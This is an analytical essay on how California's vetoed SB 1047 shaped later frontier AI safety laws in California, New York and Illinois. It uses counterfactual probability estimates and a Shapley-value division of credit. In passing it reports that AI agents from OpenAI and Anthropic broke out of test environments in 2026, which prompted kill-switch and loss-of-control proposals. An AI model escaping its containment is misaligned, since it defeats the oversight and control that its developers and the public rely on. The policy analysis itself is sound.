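Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes "No Robo Bosses Act"*, he shared McNerney's concerns but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to "the most innocuous tools", such as scheduling software. He also thought the bill duplicated existing rules.

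McNerney introduced a revised bill, SB 947, on 2 February 2026, a month before the Legislature's deadline to override the first veto. He said it addressed the governor's concerns, according to MLex's *California senator reintroduces No Robo Bosses Act after last year's veto* (2026). The bill kept the rule against relying solely on AI, but its notice duties seem to have shrunk. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes a worker's right to know whether AI was used in their discipline or dismissal and to ask for the data behind the decision.

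The bill also changed in the Legislature. In February, McNerney's office said it would require "independent verification" when AI assisted a decision. By the time it passed, the office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* referred only to "verification". Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026.

The bill's sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions, had unusual leverage. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions were pushing nine AI bills and had said Newsom's decisions on them would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of the nine. The 2028 Democratic primary may have mattered more to the bill's outcome than McNerney's redraft.

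### Children's chatbots

AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, was the strictest of the three. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots, which are designed to simulate a relationship with the user, if they were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging harms such as suicide, violence or disordered eating. Newsday reported that the state could have sought $25,000 per violation.

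Newsom vetoed it on the same day as SB 7. Hours earlier, he had signed SB 243, a milder chatbot law by Senator Steve Padilla that relied on disclosures and protocols for responding to suicidal users. According to PYMNTS, he wrote that the state could not prepare young people for AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". But he also promised to build on SB 243 and "to develop a bill next year", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

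The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, planned a new bill, and its chief advocacy officer, Danny Weiss, told reporters that "we have to have a better understanding of what the governor's concerns are", according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). A week after the veto, the group also filed a proposal to put the question to voters, who can enact a law without the governor.

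MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* found that the proposed ballot measure reused much of AB 1064's language and added independent safety audits and damages of up to $1 million per child, or three times the actual harm if that was more. Supporters needed 546,651 signatures to get it on the ballot.

CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI filed a rival ballot measure mirroring SB 243 in December. In January, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals. Other child safety advocates objected that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI and, according to LAist, that the definition of harm ignored mental and emotional distress. The partners dropped the effort, and legislators used its framework as a starting point for two bills, SB 1119 by Padilla and AB 2023 by Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks.

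By July, SB 1119 also covered severe and foreseeable emotional harm, which partly addressed the advocates' complaint. It no longer made a minor's access depend on a chatbot's capabilities. Instead, operators would have to assess the risks, prevent the chatbot from encouraging specified harmful behaviour, and limit children to two hours a day unless a parent changed the settings. They would also need annual independent audits. Fines were lower than in AB 1064, at up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 per child for an intentional one.

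Newsom signed SB 1119, which Bauer-Kahan co-authored, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reported that OpenAI supported the law, which legislators named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. The law descends partly from AB 1064 and partly from SB 243, which Newsom had already signed.

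### Two vetoes too recent to judge

On 30 September 2026, the day he signed SB 947, Newsom vetoed two AI bills that labour leaders had backed to protect health care workers, Johnson reported. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the labour federation, said regulating AI in health care was unfinished work, so the unions will probably try again.

Neither bill can be reintroduced until the Legislature elected in November first meets on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so any new version would go to his successor, who may be more receptive.

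### Comparing the cases

The table sets SB 1047 beside the three bills that have had time to return.

| | SB 1047 | HB 2094 | SB 7 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoed | September 2024 | March 2025 | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| Main requirement | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI | A human role in firing and discipline | No harmful companion chatbots for minors |
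| Stated objection | Covers only the largest models, on thin evidence | Burdens business | Notice rules too broad, and overlap with existing rules | Could amount to a ban for minors |
| Did the governor want a law? | Yes, and he promised to work on one | No sign of it | He shared the concern | Yes, and he promised a bill the next year |
| Author active in the next attempt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as one of several |
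| Governor at the next attempt | Same | New | Same | Same |
| Organised sponsor | AI safety and economic justice groups | None evident | Labour federation | Common Sense Media |
| Events that raised concern | New evidence about model abilities | None evident | Fears about AI and jobs | A teenager's death, before the veto |
| What followed by December 2026 | SB 53, a narrower law, after 12 months | Plan for a health care version, with no law reported | SB 947, a law with narrower notice duties, after just under 12 months | Ballot measure, then SB 1119, a law that regulates chatbots instead of withholding them, after 11 months |

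The three bills that came back are very similar. All are from California, where Newsom vetoed the first version and signed the second, and each had an organised sponsor and an author who stayed involved. The Virginia bill differs from them on most of the factors compared, so almost any of those factors could explain its failure, and four cases are too few to show which ones did.

Maldonado's continued presence in office was clearly not enough to revive HB 2094, and neither was a new governor, at least in the first year. If waiting for a new executive helps, the bill should have had better prospects under a Democrat, but one legislative session is a short test. An outright invitation from the governor may not be necessary, because SB 7 came back after a veto message that expressed sympathy but contained no promise that anyone has quoted.

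Concern after a particular event can't fully explain the chatbot law. Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. His death and the lawsuit were already part of the debate when Newsom vetoed the stricter bill, AB 1064, that October.

These cases are more useful for interpreting veto messages. Newsom objected to SB 7's notice requirements, and SB 947 narrowed them. He objected that AB 1064 might keep minors from using chatbots, and SB 1119 lets them use chatbots with limits. SB 53, by contrast, did little to meet his main objection to SB 1047. The first two cases suggest that Newsom could describe the changes he wanted when he chose to, which makes it a little more likely that his message on SB 1047 left out some of his real objections.

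The success of all three California bills is weak evidence of how often vetoed AI bills return as law. If each had an even chance, all three would succeed one time in eight. The three are also not a random sample, because reporters covered all of them heavily. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* counted six vetoed privacy and AI bills in 2025. If SB 7 and AB 1064 were the only two of the six to return, the rate for that year was one in three.

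### How often frontier safety bills become law

Few states have tried to regulate frontier models. Of the 1,102 AI bills that MultiState had tracked by October 2025, 320 were about deepfakes and only about a dozen, in nine states, were AI safety bills like SB 53. Two of the dozen became law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

That rate is higher than the 11 percent of all New York bills that the governor signed in 2023–24, but the difference means little with so few bills. One fewer signature would have halved the rate. The count also depends on how MultiState treated matching bills in a legislature's two houses, since the RAISE Act began as a bill in each.

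Illinois's SB 315 is the only new state law in 2026 that puts safety duties on frontier developers, bringing the total to three. Nobody seems to have published a count of the bills introduced in 2026. If there were a dozen, as in 2025, three of 24 bills became law over the two years, or one in eight. If there were three dozen, which is plausible after two states had shown that such a law could pass, the rate falls to one in 16.

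Frontier bills that have not become law, such as those in Michigan and Massachusetts, also matter for judging SB 1047. There seems to be no study of how much text they share with the vetoed bill. If they borrowed from it as heavily as New York's first draft did, then such borrowing was common among frontier bills whether or not they passed, and it would not help explain why three states enacted theirs.

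## Would the later laws have passed without SB 1047?

California would probably have enacted a frontier AI law at some point without SB 1047, but probably not in 2025. The argument that the vetoed bill kept its value depends on that difference in timing and on three other claims. In full it runs:

1. The later laws contain provisions from SB 1047.
2. Without the bill, those laws would have come later, been weaker or not passed at all.
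3. The provisions that survived are worth having.
4. The opposition that the bill provoked did less harm than the laws do good.

### Whose provisions are they?

A critic can accept that the later laws resemble SB 1047 and still argue that they didn't need it, because safety frameworks and the FLOP threshold had older sources, as CSIS argues. The bill's own supporters helped make this case. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) reports that they defended the bill as merely formalising promises that companies had made to the White House in 2023 and at Seoul in 2024. Another legislator could have formalised the same promises.

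However, some clauses have no such source, including the CalCompute consortium, New York's "reasonable belief" trigger and the wording of the Illinois audit requirement. These clauses show that SB 1047's language reached all three states, but not that anyone needed it to write the main duties.

SB 1047 also influenced what drafters left out. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, attribute the 2025 bills' focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, and note that those bills avoided its liability provisions. "Weaker" is therefore the most doubtful word in the second claim, because SB 1047 may have led to laws that passed sooner but were milder.

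### If nobody had written SB 1047

Suppose Wiener had never published SB 294 or introduced SB 1047, but President Biden's executive order, the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the incidents of 2026 had still happened.

Without SB 1047, a legislator who wanted to write a frontier bill in 2025 would still have had plenty of material in the companies' frameworks and the Seoul text. Voters were favourable too. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post based on anonymous supporters' accounts, reports that Californians backed the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose neutral wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

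But few people were ready to use the material. Phillips-Robins and Singer call SB 1047 the first state or national bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. The executive order was public from October 2023, yet the New York and Michigan bills date from 2025, after the veto. The Michigan bill, by the Republican Sarah Lightner, uses SB 1047's term "safety and security protocol". The field was still small in 2026, when Moses, in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, cited an estimate that only 15 people worked full time on AI safety legislation in California.

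Without a veto, Newsom would also have had no reason to convene his experts, whose report let him present SB 53 as following his own panel's advice. A first bill in 2025 would have lacked that support, and opponents would have had no harsher bill to compare it with. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reported that Silicon Valley did not seem to be "at war" with SB 53, and a Meta spokesman called the bill a step towards balanced regulation. This reaction was partly due to the milder text and perhaps partly to the contrast with SB 1047, but the record doesn't show how much each contributed. About a one in four chance of a California law in 2025 without SB 1047 seems a reasonable estimate.

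New York's law would have been even less likely to pass without SB 1047. Bores and Gounardes built their first text from SB 1047's clauses, and Hochul signed only after SB 53 gave her a substitute for that text. The two legislators might have wanted a frontier AI bill anyway, but Hochul would have had to be the first governor to sign one.

Illinois is harder to judge because events were also influencing AI policy by then. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. CSIS reports that the Trump administration, which opposed state AI laws, then briefly explored some form of government review before release. The Illinois Legislature passed SB 315 weeks later. That was too little time to draft such a bill from scratch, and its sponsors took most of the text from two enacted laws.

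A law would probably have come eventually because of the 2026 incidents. In September, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how California could require outside evaluation, independent verification of safety frameworks and a kill switch, and how it could extend incident reporting to loss of control. Kuang reported that some of these measures came from the bill Newsom had vetoed, and attributed Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted that the order did not yet require a shutoff. In November Newsom released the recommendations and promoted the kill switch, according to LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

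If the same alarm had arisen when California had no frontier law, legislators would probably have passed one in 2027. Most California laws take effect the following January, as Moses points out, so it would have applied from January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. Newsom had floated the idea of a special legislative session, which could have brought a law into force during 2027.

### If Wiener had started with a narrow bill

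After the veto, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, proposed splitting it into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. In one counterfactual, Wiener does this from the start and introduces something like SB 53 in February 2024.

Newsom might well have signed a narrow bill. He wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days. Kohler and Klaus thought that SB 1047 attracted so much opposition partly because its first version contained perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that alarmed developers of open models. A narrow bill would have given opponents less to organise around.

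Astral Codex Ten doubted that any compromise would have worked, because Wiener had already weakened SB 1047 a great deal and the large companies had ignored his concessions. It answered Ball with a socialist saying, "That already was the compromise." Donors were also pressing for a veto. Ron Conway, a wealthy Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. The governor would also have had no expert report to rely on.

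Companies ignored Wiener's concessions, but he made the largest ones in August, after the opposition had formed. Their response is therefore weak evidence of how they would have treated a bill that was narrow in February. Newsom's stated objection about model size might not have been an obstacle either, since he later signed SB 53.

If California had considered a milder bill in 2024 instead of SB 1047, with a 40 percent chance of being signed that year and a 60 percent chance of succeeding in 2025 after a veto, the chance of a California law by the end of 2025 would have been 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 76 percent. New York would have had a mild text to copy a year earlier. But nobody would have drafted the audit clause that reappeared in Illinois, unless they took the idea from accounting or from the EU's debate over outside evaluators.

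### If Newsom had signed SB 1047

The day before the veto, prediction markets put the chance that the governor would sign SB 1047 at 33 percent. If he had signed it, California would have had a stricter law a year earlier than it did, and SB 53 would have been unnecessary in 2025, except perhaps to correct the earlier law.

If SB 1047 had become law, other states would probably have used its text, as they later used SB 53's, and might have adopted stricter duties as a result. Hochul could still have asked to replace the RAISE Act with California's law, but that law would have included a release ban and audits. But companies would have fought each state's version harder, and more members of Congress might have voted to override state laws if one of them bound every large laboratory.

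Share prices offer a small test of how much damage investors expected from SB 1047. If investors thought signing the bill would cut AI companies' value by 6 percent, and gave signing a one-third chance, the veto should have raised prices by about 2 percent. Astral Codex Ten found that Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by an average of about half a percent, the same as the NASDAQ index. These companies are huge and diversified, so the test can't show how the law would have affected start-ups, or OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares.

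The table gives rough chances for each history. They are judgements from the evidence above and could easily be wrong by 15 points.

| History | California frontier law by end of 2025 | New York law by end of 2026 | Illinois law with audits by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SB 1047 | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Narrow bill in 2024 | 76% | 55% | 15% |
| SB 1047 signed | 100%, and stricter | 65% | 45% |
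| What happened | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |

On these figures, the California and New York laws depended more on someone starting early than on SB 1047 in particular. The Illinois audit requirement depended much more on SB 1047 itself, because later drafters could copy strict clauses only from a bill that had proposed them.

### Are the surviving provisions worth having?

Critics doubt that disclosure without a safety standard is worth much. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) calls the removal of SB 1047's release rules "political rather than technical". Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the late amendments to the whistleblower rules. The attack on Hugging Face strengthened their case.

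The best reply is that SB 53 gave people a law to amend, and amending a law should be quicker than starting from nothing. OpenAI's request for stricter rules in August 2026 and Newsom's order in September both built on SB 53.

A weak law can also delay a strong one by letting politicians say that they have dealt with the problem. Something like this happened for ten months, while Newsom described SB 53 as a model for the country, but he still asked for more once something had gone wrong. If the Legislature now enacts the kill switch and mandatory verification, SB 53 will look like a first step; otherwise, the critics will have the stronger argument.

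### What people said about it afterwards

On the day of the veto, Wiener called it a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations (*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). The bill's three sponsors also called the veto a setback, but claimed that the bill had put AI safety at the forefront of a national movement (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Astral Codex Ten argued that supporters had shown they could oppose large technology companies, had earned some respect on the left and had discovered that most Californians agreed with them.

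The claim that SB 1047 set the agenda has more support from later events than most claims of this kind. Phillips-Robins and Singer, who had no part in the campaign, wrote in July 2025 that much of the debate over state regulation of frontier AI stemmed from SB 1047.

Some critics who favoured regulation were unhappy with the bill before it reached Newsom. *California SB 1047* (Eleveld and Jaisimha, 2024) called it a "cautionary lesson" in how lobbyists weaken a bill. Ball called it a sweeping bill that was "biting off more than it could chew", according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits. He also feared that its supporters would ally with unions and other critics of technology and turn AI safety into an ordinary left-wing cause.

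A year later Ball was milder. He told Transformer that SB 53 would not ease most Americans' worries about AI, but "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". Andreessen Horowitz softened less. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* reported that Collin McCune, speaking for the firm, warned that SB 53 might squeeze out start-ups, a complaint the firm had also made about SB 1047.

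Predictions made in the days after the veto are more useful than the verdicts because events have since tested them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, expected Newsom to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves. A commenter on *SB 1047 gets vetoed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expected no "mimicry" of the bill except by the people and organisations behind it.

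| Prediction in autumn 2024 | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A policy victory would follow the next year, or soon after | Astral Codex Ten | Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later, but it was much milder |
| The industry would face a harsher bill next time | Supporters quoted by Astral Codex Ten | SB 53 asked less of companies than SB 1047 did |
| Nobody else would imitate the bill | LessWrong commenter | Wrong, since Bores and Gounardes copied parts of it in New York |
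| California would regulate uses, not models | Mowshowitz | Half right, since Newsom signed laws on chatbots and on automated firing as well as SB 53 |
| Separate efforts on the bill's parts would produce "something sensible" | Ball, quoted by Astral Codex Ten | Fairly accurate for transparency and, in Illinois, for audits |

Supporters were right about the timing of the later laws, but they expected stronger ones because they assumed a defeated coalition would return with larger demands. Wiener found new allies in the unions but returned with smaller demands.

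Wiener has since become more critical of the compromise. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that he thinks Newsom should have gone with the original bill. SB 1047 included audits and a kill switch, and Wiener said he supported both in November 2026, just after winning his seat in Congress, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

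### Did the bill provoke a backlash?

Opposition to SB 1047 grew quickly in 2024. The Assembly's list in June had more supporters than opponents, but according to Pluribus News, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one by the Legislature's last vote in August. Pluribus News described the fight as the start of a new chapter in technology lobbying in Sacramento. Eight members of Congress from California also came out against the bill, which Pho calls unusual in a state debate. In 2025, a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws was proposed and the industry launched super PACs, some of whose donors had fought SB 1047.

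There is little evidence that SB 1047 caused the later push against state AI laws. Companies had already fought California over privacy and children's safety online. Frontier safety accounted for only a tiny share of state AI bills, so an industry that wanted a single national rulebook had ample reason to seek one without SB 1047. Phillips-Robins and Singer discuss both the bill and the moratorium without saying that one led to the other, and Transformer doesn't attribute the super PACs to the bill. The Senate also rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, so if SB 1047 had turned Congress against state laws, the effect did not show in that vote.

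Later federal efforts are stronger evidence of a backlash. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Moses says that California's are among its targets. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would impose a three-year suspension of state laws on AI development, the field that SB 1047 opened up. But according to CSIS, the draft also bases its own frontier rules on the main elements of the states' approach. A federal law with a similar framework and outside audits twice a year would override SB 53 but require more of developers.

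The more lasting harm from SB 1047 may be that defeating it prepared opponents to fight later bills. Companies and investors came away with tested arguments, paid lobbyists and a governor who had listened to them. Many of them used the same methods against SB 53. Nobody can say how much of this they would have developed anyway in response to the hundreds of other AI bills.

### An illustrative estimate

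Putting numbers on the four claims shows which of them the argument depends on most. This estimate values one year of SB 1047 in force in California at 1, and compares what happened with what would have happened if nobody had written the bill.

- SB 53 did become law in 2025, so its probability with SB 1047 is 1. Without SB 1047 it is 0.25.
- If no law had passed in 2025, the first would have taken effect in 2028, so SB 53 gained two years.
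- Each year of SB 53 is worth 0.3. That falls between the 12 percent of SB 1047's provisions, weighted by importance, that came back intact and the 55 percent that came back in any form.
- The backlash raised the chance of a three-year federal override by 10 percentage points. Each year of override would cost 0.5, because California's law might have become stronger than SB 53 by then.

The gain is (1 − 0.25) × 2 × 0.3 = 0.45. The backlash subtracts 0.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.15, leaving 0.30, which is equivalent to about three and a half months of SB 1047. The next table shows the result of changing one input at a time.

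| Input | Starting value | Range | Result across the range | Value at which the result is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 2025 law without SB 1047 | 25% | 10% to 50% | 0.39 to 0.15 | 75% |
| Years gained | 2 | 1 to 3 | 0.08 to 0.53 | 8 months |
| Yearly value of SB 53 | 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.5 | 0.08 to 0.60 | 0.1 |
| Added chance of a federal override | 10 points | 0 to 40 points | 0.45 to −0.15 | 30 points |
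| Yearly cost of an override | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.45 to 0.15 | 1.5 |

The added chance of an override is the only input that can change the sign of the result within its range. That range is so wide because this input has the least evidence behind it. Attributing 30 extra percentage points to SB 1047 seems excessive, given how many other state AI laws the industry wanted to override.

The other inputs determine how much backlash it would take to make the bill a net loss. If the chance of a law without SB 1047 was 50 percent and the bill gained only one year, the gain falls to 0.15, and any backlash above 10 points outweighs it. Someone who thinks the laws were coming anyway should therefore worry much more about preemption than someone who doesn't. Counting New York and Illinois would increase both the gain and the cost, since an override would suspend their laws too.

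The result also depends on what SB 1047 is compared with. With the chances given earlier, a narrow bill in 2024 would have produced an average of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.92 years of law before 2028, almost the same as the two years under SB 53. If the narrow bill had provoked no backlash, it would have produced about 0.13 years more than SB 1047.

This treats the veto as certain, which is hindsight. Before Newsom decided, SB 1047 had a one-in-three chance of becoming law and being in force for three years before 2028. That chance is worth 1.0 by itself, compared with 0.58 for the narrow bill's 1.92 years at 0.3 each. Wiener's gamble was therefore reasonable on the markets' odds, even though the vetoed bill turned out to be worth little more than a modest bill would have been, and perhaps less.

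### Dividing the credit

Different groups have credited SB 53 to different causes. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* attributed the new provisions to the governor's experts, and Encode AI (2025), a sponsor of both bills, said the provisions would codify the experts' recommendations. Transformer wrote in September that "the ghost of SB 1047 lives on in SB 53". The governor's office has since claimed the law as Newsom's own, in a statement titled *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Wiener now says Public First Action backed his campaign because he was the first lawmaker in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation. That is true of frontier safety but not of AI in general, because Colorado already had an AI law.

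Each claim can be fair by itself, but they can't be added together. Suppose that no law would have passed without the 2025 campaign for SB 53, and that the campaign would have had a 25 percent chance of success alone and a 50 percent chance with either the vetoed bill or the experts' report to build on. With both, it succeeded.

If credit depends on what would have happened without each one, the campaign gets 100 percent of the credit for the law, and the bill and the report get 50 percent each, which adds up to 200 percent.

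The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. Each contributor's share is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining.

| Order of arrival | Bill adds | Report adds | Campaign adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill, report, campaign | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Bill, campaign, report | 0 | 50 | 50 |
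| Report, bill, campaign | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Report, campaign, bill | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Campaign, bill, report | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Campaign, report, bill | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Average | 21 | 21 | 58 |

The averages add up to 100, but they don't show what would have happened without SB 1047. Newsom convened the experts because he had vetoed the bill, so without the bill there would have been no report, and the campaign alone would have had a 25 percent chance of producing a law. By that measure, SB 1047 accounts for 75 points of the chance of a law, the figure used in the estimate above.

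Both numbers are legitimate, but for different purposes. The 75 points measure how much the bill changed events. The 21 percent is the bill's share when several contributors divide the credit for one law. If an advocacy group reports the 75 points to its donors and the experts' funders report a similar figure for the panel, the same law will look like two successes.
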